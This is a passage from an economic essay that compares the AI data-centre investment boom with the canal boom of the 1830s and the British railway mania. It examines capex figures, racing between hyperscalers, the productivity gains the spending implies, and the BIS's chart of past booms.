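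Shortages also make order books harder to interpret. A customer who fears that one cloud company will run out of chips has a reason to reserve capacity with two and cancel one reservation later. Both companies then count the order, though only one will fill it.

### Testing for a response to rivals

A company's budget should change with its orders if those determine its spending, but in a race it may change after a rival's does, even though nothing has changed among the company's own customers.

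Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending guidance for 2026 between January and July. Amazon's rose from $200 billion to $220 billion, and the middle of Alphabet's range rose from $180 billion to $200 billion. A shared rise in demand or higher chip prices could explain these increases as well as a race could.

A proper test of whether companies are investing because of a race needs an event that changes one company's spending for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft provided a small example in its October guidance, when it cut $5 billion from its 2026 budget because suppliers were late. Amazon and Alphabet did not change their guidance, but neither had time to respond, since Alphabet reported on the same day and Amazon reported the next day.

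No published study seems to run this test on the AI companies. The closest, *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2021) by Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard, covers American firms in general and uses the fact that firms' markets often overlap only partly. Suppose firm A competes with firm B, and B also competes with firm C in a market where A sells nothing. An event at C can change B's investment without affecting A's customers. If A's investment then changes too, A is probably responding to B.

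They found that firms invest more when their competitors do. The effect was stronger for smaller firms with less precise information, and they concluded that managers treat competitors' investment as a clue about demand. Hyperscalers are neither small nor badly informed, but nobody has good information about demand for AI in 2030. Even clear evidence that Alphabet follows Amazon would therefore not show whether it was racing Amazon or learning from it.

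The reason for the rival's spending could show whether a company is responding to it as a sign of demand or as a threat to its market share. If Amazon built more data centres only because it could suddenly borrow more cheaply, and everyone knew this, the extra building would not be evidence of demand. A company looking for signs of demand would therefore ignore it, while one racing for market share would have to take it into account. The racing company might still respond by cutting its own budget, as the fifth firm did in the earlier worked example.

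### What the spending implies about expectations

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works for the investment firm Point72, worked backwards from the spending. They asked how much more productive managers in the AI sector must believe it has become for the investment to break even.

In their model, the amount of equipment companies want rises in proportion to productivity, and they assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. The $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 would then be just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. If productivity jumped by a factor of X shortly before 2024, companies would want a stock of $620 billion × X.

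In the first year they replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment and buy another $620 billion × (X − 1). In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, which comes to $465 billion × X altogether. Total investment from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is therefore

155 + 620(X − 1) + 465X = 1,085X − 465

Actual and projected capex over those four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives an X of about 2.7. With a smaller jump, the companies would lose money on the investment.

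This view of AI is much more optimistic than the one economists reach by studying which tasks it can do. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a 2.7-fold jump in the AI sector would add about 5 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030. They contrast this with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise the economy's productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. If further jumps of the same size follow in 2029 and 2030, they calculate that the addition to growth would be 58 points.

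The calculation does not include rivalry. One company that owned all five businesses and expected a 2.7-fold jump would invest the same $2.45 trillion, so high expectations alone can explain the whole boom.

They can do so because Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies as a group are not destroying value. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong in two ways. Managers may be too optimistic about the technology, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or the companies may be investing to win market shares that add up to more than the whole market, in which case their total investment is more than any consistent set of beliefs would justify.

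Their formula gives a rough idea of how much a race would matter. If the companies were spending 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, the efficient part would be about $1.63 trillion, and X would fall from 2.7 to 1.9. At three times the efficient amount, X would be 1.2. The two approaches do not fit together exactly, because his standard is the benefit to society and theirs is the value to the companies. The same capex is thus consistent with either a belief that AI has nearly tripled the sector's productivity or a belief in a modest improvement and a fierce race.

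To address the problem, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming that it ignored its rivals and expected to be the sole survivor. The implied jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They take this as a sign that expectations are high even when each company is considered separately.

The spread between the companies does not fit that reading well. All five are buying much the same technology, and it is hard to see why Oracle should expect three times the improvement that Amazon does. Some of the difference arises because Amazon's 2022 capex, the starting point, included warehouses. But Oracle was also a small cloud provider in 2022 and is trying to become a large one. When a company expands to take customers from others, this formula overstates the productivity improvement it expects.

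Another weakness is that the 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion makes up nearly 45% of the total. The 2026 figure matters less, because replacing the forecasts used in June with the October guidance only moves X from 2.69 to 2.73.

### Whether a few companies will dominate

Racing for dominance makes sense only if a company could achieve it. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why that might be possible. Training a leading model has a large fixed cost, so the cost per customer falls as a company gains customers. If training costs $5 billion, that is $50 each for 100 million customers and $5 each for a billion. A single model can also do many different jobs, so a company that has paid for one can enter new markets cheaply. Korinek and Vipra worried that one provider could come to dominate the market, and that companies controlling several stages of production,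 from computing power to finished products, could shut out rivals. They described competition at the time as fierce, but thought the market might become concentrated later.

Two years on, the top companies are still very close. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied with Anthropic's. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equalled about four months of normal progress, but it lasted about a week.

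The BIS described a belief that a few companies would win, not just one, so a tie between two companies does not contradict it. Two companies with equally good models could still take most of the profit. Newcomers are stronger evidence against the belief. Meta launched its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, only in October 2026, which suggests that a company with enough money can still catch up with the leaders, or come close.

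The leading AI companies also face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on 1 December. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) in The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A report by two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) in The Record.

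Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for any job that last year's best model could do. The leaders can still charge a lot for the hardest work, where a 20-point gap in test scores matters, and they may keep customers who have built their systems around one model. The evidence of late 2026 therefore counts against a winner-take-most market for models, though test scores don't measure profits and the market is young.

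Much of the capital spending comes from companies that do not need to win the AI race. Amazon rents computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and will do well if either succeeds. It competes with Microsoft and Google for cloud customers, but the three have shared that market for years. The belief that falling behind means losing everything fits an AI lab much better than it fits Amazon.

### Why short leads can prolong the spending

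One would expect companies to spend less if a lead lasts only weeks or months. Suppose the best model earns its owner an extra $5 billion a month in profit. A two-year lead would then be worth $120 billion and a three-month lead $15 billion, so spending $100 billion to gain a three-month lead would lose money.

But two years have room for eight three-month leads, which together are also worth $120 billion. Shorter leads do not shrink the total prize as long as some company is always ahead and customers pay the leader the same premium. They do affect how long the race lasts. After one company wins a two-year lead, the others may give up. When a lead lasts three months, the loser can hope to win the next one, so the winner has to keep competing.

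The equipment also lasts longer than companies' leads in AI. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to 40 years, so what it builds for one generation of models will serve several more. A company that skips a year of building saves money now but will be short of computing power for the next few generations. Each company therefore has a reason to keep spending even when it doubts that the next model will pay for itself.

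A smaller premium for being ahead would weaken the race. If cheap models became good enough for most work and being ahead earned only $1 billion a month, the eight leads would be worth $24 billion in total, too little to justify current budgets. The companies would still own the data centres and would need ordinary customers to use their capacity.

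## What the BIS chart of past booms measures

The BIS bases its comparison with past booms on one panel of its June chart, Graph 11.C. Each of the panel's five lines shows investment over up to ten years as a multiple of its pre-boom trough, so a value of 3 means investment has tripled. The BIS titled the panel "Boom-bust cycles are a regular feature of past major innovations", and the notes list what each line measures.

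| Boom | Investment counted | Starting year |
|---|---|---|
| Canal mania | US spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| Railway mania | All investment in Great Britain, adjusted for inflation | 1843 |
| Roaring 20s | All US private investment in fixed assets | 1921 |
| Dotcom boom | US private investment in information processing equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI boom | Capex of the AI hyperscalers | 2023 |

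The canal and AI lines cover only the activity that was booming. The railway and 1920s lines cover nearly everything the country built, including houses and factories that had little to do with trains or electric power. The dotcom line is in between because it covers the computers and software bought by all kinds of businesses.

### How the choice of series changes the picture

Suppose a country invests 100 a year, of which its railway companies invest 5. The companies then raise their investment to 25, and everyone else's stays the same. The same boom has multiplied railway investment by 5 but the country's total investment by only 1.2, from 100 to 120.

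For AI, the BIS used the narrow kind of series. The five hyperscalers' capex was about $150 billion in 2023. The $381 billion for 2025 is 2.5 times that amount, and the $795 billion planned for 2026 is 5.3 times, though the scale on the BIS chart is marked only up to 4. In March, *After the AI Crash* (2026) put their 2026 capex at about $700 billion, or 4.7 times the 2023 level.

The AI boom looks small on the measure that the BIS used for the 1920s, US private fixed investment, which was roughly $5 trillion in 2023. If the hyperscalers' extra $645 billion were the only change since then, and they spent all of it in the United States, investment in 2026 would be 1.13 times its 2023 level.

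A low starting year also raises every later value. If the railway companies in the example had invested only 2.5 in a bad first year, the same 25 would be a multiple of 10. Two of the BIS's starting years fell in or just after slumps, so part of the growth that followed was ordinary recovery. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) attributes low British investment from 1841 to 1844 to a deep depression, and the United States was in a severe recession in 1921.

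This problem barely affects the AI line. Starting it a year earlier, in 2022, when the hyperscalers spent $155 billion, would lower the 2026 multiple only from 5.3 to 5.1. The dotcom line may have the opposite problem and understate the boom. It starts in 1995, but Aldasoro and colleagues started the same series in 1994 in their January bulletin. If investment was already rising by then, the later start makes the boom look smaller.

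Inflation also affects the comparison, but the notes mention adjusting for it only in the railway series. Hyperscalers report capex in current dollars, and the prices of what they buy have been rising. In their July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues reported that US export prices for goods with high AI content had risen markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or stayed broadly flat. Some of the increase in capex therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

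The panel is good evidence that hyperscalers' spending has grown extremely fast, but we can tell very little from the height of the AI line about whether this boom is bigger than the railway mania or the 1920s boom.

### The same booms as shares of GDP

Dividing investment by GDP removes the distortion from a low starting value. When Aldasoro and colleagues did this in January, the AI boom looked fairly ordinary. AI investment had risen by around 1% of US GDP, which was half the rise in the dotcom boom and less than a fifth of the rise in Japan's property boom or in Australia's mining boom, which ended in 2012.

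The dotcom figure in this comparison includes IT equipment and software throughout the economy, whereas the AI figure includes only data centres and factories that make IT hardware. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, on the broader measure, US IT investment had reached 5% of GDP by mid-2025, above its peak in 2000. The 5% includes a lot of software and equipment that businesses would have bought anyway, so it doesn't show that the AI boom is larger than the dotcom boom, but the AI boom is probably more than half as large.

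The 1% is also a rough estimate, based on US statistics for spending on data centre construction and the bulletin's assumption that the equipment inside costs three times as much. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues gave a figure of 0.8% for what appear to be the same categories, lower than the January figure even though spending had surged in the meantime. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point therefore mean little.

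Newer figures are higher. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the economic research firm TS Lombard expected US investment in AI and data centres to reach about 2% of GDP in 2026. By the companies' own figures, the five hyperscalers' capex was about 0.5% of US GDP in 2023 and will be about 2.5% in 2026, if GDP is roughly $32 trillion. That rise of 2 percentage points is as large as the dotcom boom's. The capex figures include data centres abroad and some of Amazon's warehouses, but exclude spending by other companies. The fund manager Vanguard estimates a smaller total rise of about 1.1 points in the first three to four years of the boom, which was still faster than it had forecast in December 2025.

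By these estimates, the AI boom is now 50% to 100% of the size of the dotcom boom, but still less than half the size of the Japanese and Australian booms.

Some descriptions of the AI boom's size seem to conflict but can all be true. The economics newsletter Apricitas wrote that, as a share of the economy, the AI boom is far larger than the broadband build-out was at its peak. That can be true even if AI is smaller than the dotcom boom, because broadband was only one part of it. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky put telecoms investment at 1% of GDP at its peak and AI at 1.2% in 2025, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Similarly, Rungcharoenkitkul wrote in *The AI investment race* that AI ranks among the largest technology-driven booms in US history, a category that excludes Japanese property and Australian mining.

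TS Lombard's claim that AI was on track to overtake America's railway boom of the late nineteenth century as the country's biggest infrastructure project is harder to accept. Kedrosky's figure for railroads is 6% of GDP, three times TS Lombard's own figure for AI in 2026. AI could overtake the railways in dollars, but it is far behind as a share of GDP in a single year.

#### British railways at their peak

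The British railway mania was even larger. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) estimated that total spending was equivalent to $4–5 trillion for the US economy at the time of writing, or about 30% of a year's GDP. That averages about 6% a year over the five years of the mania, and the peak year must have been higher.

According to Odlyzko, railway investment in the peak year, 1847, was about three quarters the size of the national budget. The government was spending a little under £60 million a year, so railway companies invested roughly £43 million. That was 7–9% of GDP, which he puts at £460–600 million during the mania. The lower end is more likely, since the economy had grown by 1847. A 7% share is also consistent with the article *Revolutionary road*, in which total British investment rises from 5% of GDP in 1844 to 13% in 1847.

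The estimate also shows that the BIS's line for the railway mania would be much higher if it counted only railways. Odlyzko put railway investment at 1% of GDP or more in 1843. If it rose from 1% to 7% in four years, it grew about sevenfold, compared with 5.3-fold for the hyperscalers in three years.

The table separates annual spending from the rise during a boom, because sources report one or the other.

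| Boom | Annual spending at or near the peak | Rise during the boom |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7–9% of GDP | |
| Railroads, in Kedrosky's comparison | 6% of GDP | |
| Japanese property and Australian mining | | more than 5 points |
| US IT equipment and software, 1994–2000 | | about 2 points |
| British railways, 1838 and 1839 | about 2% of GDP | |
| AI in the United States, 2026 | about 2% of GDP | 1.1–2 points |
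| US telecoms | 1% of GDP | |

Imports make the AI boom less important to the US economy than its share of GDP implies. When an American company buys $10 billion of chips from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, so US GDP does not change. In the two years to October 2025, net imports of IT products grew by almost half a percent of GDP, according to the column in Advisor Perspectives. A collapse in AI spending would therefore do some of its damage in Asia. South Korea is especially exposed, since five firms brought in 43% of its export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, as Aldasoro and colleagues noted in July.

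### Growth after earlier booms

In January, Aldasoro and colleagues also compared GDP growth one year after each investment boom ended with average growth during the boom. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average.

Only six of the booms in the study had ended: the dotcom boom, the Japanese and Australian booms, two American oil booms and a Canadian resource boom. Only the dotcom boom began with a new technology, so the average reflects booms in oil, mining and property more than booms in technologies like AI.

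Part of the slowdown occurs because rising investment adds to GDP growth, and this contribution disappears when investment levels off. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that data centres and chip factories added 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth over three years. If this spending levelled off, growth would slow by that much. If AI investment of 2% of GDP fell by half within a year, this would reduce GDP by 1% before allowing for imports. Shareholders and lenders would also lose money.

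Other events also affect the average. When the first of the American oil booms ended in 1981, the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation with very high interest rates, which caused much of the recession that followed. With only six cases, one such coincidence can move the average a lot.

The dotcom boom is evidence against reading the height of a line in the BIS chart as a forecast of the damage, since it was small relative to GDP but had the worst first-year slowdown of the six booms. Japan's economy stayed sluggish for decades after its bubble burst, whereas no long slump followed the dotcom boom, as *Revolutionary road* points out.

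Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that booms raise growth over the medium term, even when a new technology drives them. Their test was demanding because they compared average growth in the five years after each boom with growth during the boom. A technology that permanently raised an economy's normal growth rate from 2% to 2.5% would fail this test if growth reached 4% while companies were building. Five years may also be too short. Railways and the internet disappointed at first but eventually produced sizeable returns, according to EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy questions.

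### Booms that the BIS left out

All four of the BIS's precedents ended in a fall in investment and a recession. The title of its panel is about how regularly this happens, but testing that would require a list of investment surges chosen without regard to how they ended. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls the analogy with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous", and its own list of candidates includes radio, cars and personal computers.

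The chart's most awkward omission is Britain's first railway boom, in the 1830s. Investors put about £70 million into it, and in 1838 and 1839 they were spending about 2% of GDP a year, the same share as AI spending in the United States in 2026. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, but Odlyzko shows that construction continued for about six more years, through financial panics and a depression, and that the railways then became profitable. The average return on shareholders' capital reached 4.4% in 1843 and 5.1% in 1844, when government bonds yielded about 3%. These returns were satisfactory, though well below the 10–15% dividends that promoters had promised.

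Share prices did not predict this outcome while the lines were under construction. By January 1840, investors had put £18.0 million into a group of major lines that excluded the three best established, and the stock market value of those lines was £14.9 million. An observer that year could reasonably have called the boom a failure. Odlyzko argues that standard works on business cycles have mostly ignored or misdescribed the boom because it does not fit the expected pattern. If he is right, anyone who picks precedents from those works will find mostly busts.

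#### How often steep rises in share prices end in a crash

A better way to choose cases is to set a rule in advance and take every case that meets it, as the financial economists Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) did in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had more than doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of the 40, the shares fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

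A crash was thus much more likely than usual. An industry had only a 14% chance of one in a randomly chosen two-year period, according to a summary of the study in Advisor Perspectives (2017). The risk also grew with the size of the rise, from 20% after a gain of 50% relative to the market to 53% after a gain of 100% and 80% after 150%. In other countries, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 steep rises, of which 53 ended in a crash.

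The software industry met the test three times, in August 1978, October 1992 and March 1999. Its shares rose by 128% in the two years after the first date and by 42% in the two years after the second, but fell by 36% in the two years after the third. Only the third date fell within a boom on the BIS's list of precedents.

Those 40 cases are less independent than they look. Four of the crashes were in industries that took part in the boom of the late 1920s, and four more were in technology industries during the dotcom boom. The BIS's chart already includes both booms. Without these eight cases, 13 of the remaining 32 (41%) ended in a crash, which is still about three times the usual risk.

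Despite the high risk of a crash, the 40 industries together did about as well as the market over the two years after a steep rise, because gains in the industries that did not crash offset losses in those that did. The industries that crashed had first risen by another 30% on average.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) starts from inventions instead of share prices. It examines 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and finds a bubble in 73% of cases, meaning that shares in the companies behind the innovation rose rapidly and later fell. Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical or attracted more public attention, and AI is radical and has attracted a lot of attention. These findings support the BIS's title much more strongly than its own four cases do.

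In the same study, however, shareholders who held on from the start of a bubble to its end still earned more than a normal return. That result may be too favourable, because the study's list of major innovations leaves out technologies that attracted investment but failed.

Both studies measure share prices, but the BIS was warning about overinvestment, which share prices don't reliably indicate. Railway shares crashed in the 1830s, yet the money invested in the lines earned a decent return. An industry can also build far too much without its shares ever having doubled. The 53% is therefore not the probability that AI companies have overinvested, whether judged by investors' returns or by any other standard.

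### What four or five cases can support

Even four cases chosen at random would reveal little about how often booms fail. If half of all investment booms ended badly, all four cases in a random sample would be failures one time in 16. Four failures would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is above half, but not enough to tell whether it is 60% or 95%.

The BIS did not choose its cases at random, so they cannot support even that much. If there had been 100 investment booms and only four had ended in recession, someone who picked cases by looking for recessions would still have found that four out of four booms ended in one. Adding AI as a fifth line does not help, because its outcome is unknown.

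One past boom is enough to show that an outcome is possible. In the railway mania of the 1840s, the trains ran but shareholders still lost heavily, so working technology does not guarantee that investors are safe. The 1830s boom shows that a speculative rush into new infrastructure does not have to end in losses.

Those two booms involved the same technology in the same country, only about a decade apart, so neither the technology nor the country can explain why one was profitable and the other was not. Odlyzko attributes the losses of the 1840s to railways that cost more than expected to build and run, and to demand that fell short of forecasts. Investors can watch for both problems in AI without knowing how often booms fail.

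## The canal boom of the 1830s and the British railway boom of the 1840s

New York State built the Erie Canal between 1817 and 1825, connecting New York City to the Great Lakes by way of the Hudson River. The canal cost about $7 million. In *Digging the Dirt at Public Expense*, Engerman and Sokoloff (2004) argue that the state built it largely because no private firm could have managed a project of that size. The legislature set aside two taxes to pay the interest in case the tolls fell short, but the tolls brought in more than expected even before the canal was complete.

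Other states wanted the same success, and some stood to lose trade to New York. Farmers near the Great Lakes could now ship grain through New York City, which took business that merchants in Philadelphia and Baltimore had hoped to win. Pennsylvania started its own canal system in 1826, but its main line had to cross the Allegheny Mountains, partly by rail, and never matched the Erie. *The market for American state government bonds* (Kim and Wallis, 2005) reports that by 1836 the canals of New York and Ohio were earning more than their running costs and interest, while Pennsylvania's were a financial disaster.

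Alexander Trotter, who published an investors' guide to American state debts in London in 1839, wrote that a canal that lost money might still benefit a state by attracting trade "which might otherwise be withdrawn, through other channels, to rival states". Trade that moves from Philadelphia to New York benefits New York, but the country as a whole gains only what it saves on transport. The same problem arises in the BIS's model of a race.

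Rivalry explains the canals of the 1820s better than those of the 1830s. Cranmer's *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (1960), the source of the estimates in the BIS's chart, identifies three waves of canal building. In the second, which began in 1836, the states north of the Ohio River received more than 30% of the money, compared with less than 10% in the other two. Many of these western canals were meant to open up farmland that had no good route to market, and a canal in Indiana could do that without taking trade from Illinois.

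### Borrowing against land

State governments paid for almost 70% of the canal building in the second wave, mostly with borrowed money. Indiana's borrowing looks reckless. In 1836, when the state's annual budget was about $50,000, its legislature authorised $10 million of bonds for canals and other transport, with interest of $500,000 a year.

Wallis, Sylla and Grinath explain in *Land, Debt, and Taxes* why legislators and their lenders could have thought this was affordable. Western states could not tax public land until five years after the federal government sold it to settlers. Sales reached a record in 1836, so Indiana, which had taxed 4 million acres in 1833, expected to tax 15 million by 1841. At $5 to $10 an acre, that land would be worth $75 million to $150 million. A tax of 0.4%, which Indiana later imposed, would raise $300,000 to $600,000 a year, enough to pay 5% interest on $6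 million to $12 million of debt.

The canals were also supposed to raise land values. Later research suggests that access to a canal or river roughly doubled the value of farmland. A canal that earned too little in tolls to be a good investment could therefore still be worth building for the state, whose tax revenue would rise, and for the landowners along the route.

But land prices were high partly because people expected the canals to be built, and the states could build them only as long as lenders trusted those prices. If construction stopped, the security for the debt would lose value just when the states needed it.

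### Canal spending after the panic of 1837

In May 1837 a financial panic forced banks across the United States to stop exchanging their notes for gold and silver. Most of the canal boom's spending came after the panic, although histories of the period often treat it as the beginning of the end for the boom. The table gives, in millions of dollars, annual canal spending from Cranmer and the value of new state bonds from Kim and Wallis, whose figures run from 1836 to 1841.

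| Year | Canal spending | State bonds issued |
|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 3.5 | |
| 1836 | 4.4 | 13 |
| 1837 | 8.2 | 21 |
| 1838 | 12.3 | 35 |
| 1839 | 13.6 | 22 |
| 1840 | 14.3 | 19 |
| 1841 | 11.7 | 6 |
| 1842 | 3.1 | |
| 1843 | 1.0 | |

Even 1840 may be too early for the peak. In a comment published with Cranmer's paper, the economist Harvey Segal pointed out that states had fallen behind in paying their contractors. In New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, contractors completed $9.1 million of work in 1841, but the states paid only $5.6 million. Counting work when it was done, rather than when it was paid for, moves the national peak to 1841. Segal also found that construction costs rose by at least a third between 1836 and 1839, so the amount of work grew less than spending did.

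A fall in canal investment therefore cannot have caused the panic of 1837, and monetary explanations are more convincing. Temin's *The Jacksonian Economy* traces the rapid growth of money and credit before the panic mainly to imports of silver from Mexico. Rousseau's *Jacksonian Monetary Policy, Specie Flows, and the Panic of 1837* attributes the panic itself mainly to transfers of government deposits between banks and to a policy that increased the demand for coin in the West. Together, these drained the largest New York City banks of their reserves.

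These explanations are compatible with an excessive canal boom. Easy credit helped people buy land, and rising land values encouraged the states to borrow. The panic interrupted the land purchases but not the state borrowing. Land sold in 1836 would become taxable in 1841 whatever happened to the banks, and states issued more bonds in 1838 than in any other year of the decade.

### The second downturn and the state defaults

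The economy had largely recovered by the autumn of 1838. The second crisis began in the summer of 1839 and stemmed from how the western states had sold their bonds. Indiana owed interest on its bonds as soon as it handed them to investment banks, but the banks were to pay for them in instalments. That summer the largest of these buyers, the Morris Canal and Banking Company of New Jersey, told Indiana that it could not pay. Other buyers defaulted too, leaving Indiana about $3.4 million short on bonds it had already issued. By autumn, work had stopped throughout the state. Illinois and Michigan, which had sold bonds in the same way, also had to slow or stop construction.

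Land values then fell, and so did the expected tax revenue. In October 1839 a large Philadelphia bank, which dealt heavily in state bonds and cotton, stopped paying out coin, and banks across the South and West followed. The depression lasted until 1843.

Temin blamed the Bank of England for the crisis of 1839. In his account, the Bank tightened credit, British investors stopped lending to American states, and the states had to abandon their projects. Kim and Wallis tested this with the prices of identical state bonds that traded in both London and New York. News took weeks to cross the Atlantic, so the trouble probably began in the market where prices moved first. In October 1839 yields jumped in New York about two months before they did in London. The same thing happened in the winter of 1842. Between January 1840 and October 1841, New York State had to offer 6.9% in New York but only 6.1%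 in London, which is hard to explain if British investors were the ones who had lost confidence.

The test compares British lenders with American ones, so it would miss a loss of confidence that was equally strong in both countries, but it does make a purely British cause unlikely. *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* goes further and argues that the critical element was heavy state borrowing followed by the collapse of building projects.

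That is the closest the canal boom comes to supporting the BIS statement that the reversal in investment induced a recession, but the timing only partly fits. Cranmer's national total and spending in the West were both still rising in 1840, after the depression had begun. Even at its peak, canal construction was only about 1% of US GDP. The halt in a few western states probably did more damage through land prices, banks and the states' credit than through lost construction work. Cranmer's series omits the railways those states were also building, so it understates how much work stopped.

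Eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 and 1842. Yields on Illinois bonds in the United States rose from less than 6% in early 1839 to more than 50% by the spring of 1842. Foreigners, mainly in Britain, held about half of all state debt and took much of the loss.

Borrowing for canals only partly explains the defaults. Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, found that about a third of all state debt had gone into banks. Mississippi, Louisiana, Arkansas and Florida had borrowed mainly for that purpose, and all four refused to repay some or all of their debt. Indiana, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Maryland had borrowed mostly for transport, and they resumed payments between 1845 and 1848. Wallis and colleagues argue that Pennsylvania and Maryland could have avoided default if they had begun taxing land sooner.

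The canals had mixed fates. The Erie carried freight into the twentieth century. The canal that Illinois finished in 1848 between Lake Michigan and the Illinois River helped make Chicago a centre of the grain trade. Pennsylvania sold its main line to a railway company in 1857 for $7.5 million, well below what it had cost, and the company closed much of it. Canals can last for a century with maintenance, but railways made many of them unprofitable within 20 years.

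### How Parliament and shareholders launched the British railways

Private companies built Britain's railways. Each new line needed its own Act of Parliament, because without one a company could not force landowners to sell. A committee of members of Parliament heard the promoters, the landowners and any rival companies that objected, then approved or rejected the line.

No one was responsible for the network as a whole. From 1844 a board of officials compared competing proposals and advised Parliament on which to approve, but the government did not back its advice and closed it in 1845. That year, according to the article *Railway Mania*, 44 committees considered new lines, each for its own part of the country. A committee could decide that a line would be useful to its region without asking whether the country had enough traffic or money for all the lines being approved.

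Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised roughly 9,500 miles of railway, more than four times the 2,240 miles in service in 1844. Companies built only about two-thirds of the authorised mileage, but the network still almost tripled by 1850, to 6,621 miles. Spending on it peaked in 1847 at around 7% of GDP.

Investors could make these promises with little cash. A new company sold shares for a small deposit and asked for the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. In *Deriving the railway mania*, Campbell (2013) compares the part-paid shares to modern derivatives, because a small payment exposed the buyer to changes in the value of the whole share.

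Suppose an investor pays a £2 deposit on a £20 share. If other investors come to expect the finished railway to be worth £22 a share, they will pay £4 for the part-paid share, since the buyer will still owe £18. A 10% rise in the railway's value has then doubled the investor's money, but a 10% fall would make the part-paid share worthless. The company could still demand the remaining £18.

Deposits of £2 also let investors sign up for ten times as many shares as they could pay for in full. When companies called for further payments, investors who had counted on selling early had to find the money, and many sold other shares to raise it. Campbell found that these calls pushed prices down. Railway shares had doubled in price between 1843 and the summer of 1845, but by the end of 1849 they had fallen by 64%.

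Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few foolish investors in the companies' records, so foolishness probably doesn't explain this. They also tested the claim that insiders had cheated the public. One version, discussed in *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003), is that wealthy Londoners used misleading accounts to swindle the provincial middle class, with the government's help. Campbell and Turner found that railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

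### Railways built to keep rivals out

The railways provide much better evidence of a race than the canals do. The first railway to reach a town could expect to keep most of the town's traffic, and an established company that did not expand might see a rival build a line across its territory. The company could oppose the rival in Parliament, but its surest defence was to own the route.

In 1845, two companies that owned the lines between Birmingham and Bristol were negotiating with the Great Western Railway, which wanted to extend its network north. John Ellis, deputy chairman of the Midland Railway, offered them a guaranteed 6% a year on their capital and won both lines. He was paying partly for the traffic and partly to keep the Great Western out. The contest raised the price of existing track without adding mileage, but companies also built new lines and branches to keep rivals out.

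Shareholders later accused the directors of the established companies of expanding recklessly. In another paper, *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015), Campbell and Turner attribute the expansion largely to the threat from newly promoted railways. On this view, building a branch line that earned only 2% could still be better for a company than letting a competitor build it and take traffic from the main line. Sundar Pichai makes a similar argument when he says that underinvesting is riskier for Google than overinvesting.

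Rivalry left Britain with more railway than it needed. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network using only what people knew at the time. He estimated that about 13,000 miles of line could have served the country as well as the 20,000 miles that existed in 1914. By that estimate, more than a third of the network was unnecessary. Casson judged the network by its benefit to society, not by what shareholders earned.

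Casson's estimate covers everything built up to 1914, including the lines of later booms, so it does not show that a third of the track laid in the 1840s was wasted. Besides rivalry between companies, he blames Parliament for failing to coordinate the lines it approved, and towns for each wanting to be a railway centre. A single planner would have had to resist all this pressure, and a company with a monopoly might have charged passengers more.

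But competition did not always protect passengers from high fares. Once two companies had built lines between the same cities, they had good reason to stop undercutting each other. In 1851 several companies agreed to share the receipts from traffic between London and northern towns, in proportions set by the politician William Gladstone. Such agreements left customers paying for two lines while benefiting less from the choice between them.

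Some railway lines that seemed to duplicate others turned out to be valuable. The Great Northern Railway won approval in 1846 for a more direct route from London towards York, despite fierce opposition from the companies that already served the north. Its line is now part of the main route from London to Edinburgh. Members of Parliament could not easily have known in 1846 which duplicate lines would be useful.

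### Why the new lines earned so little

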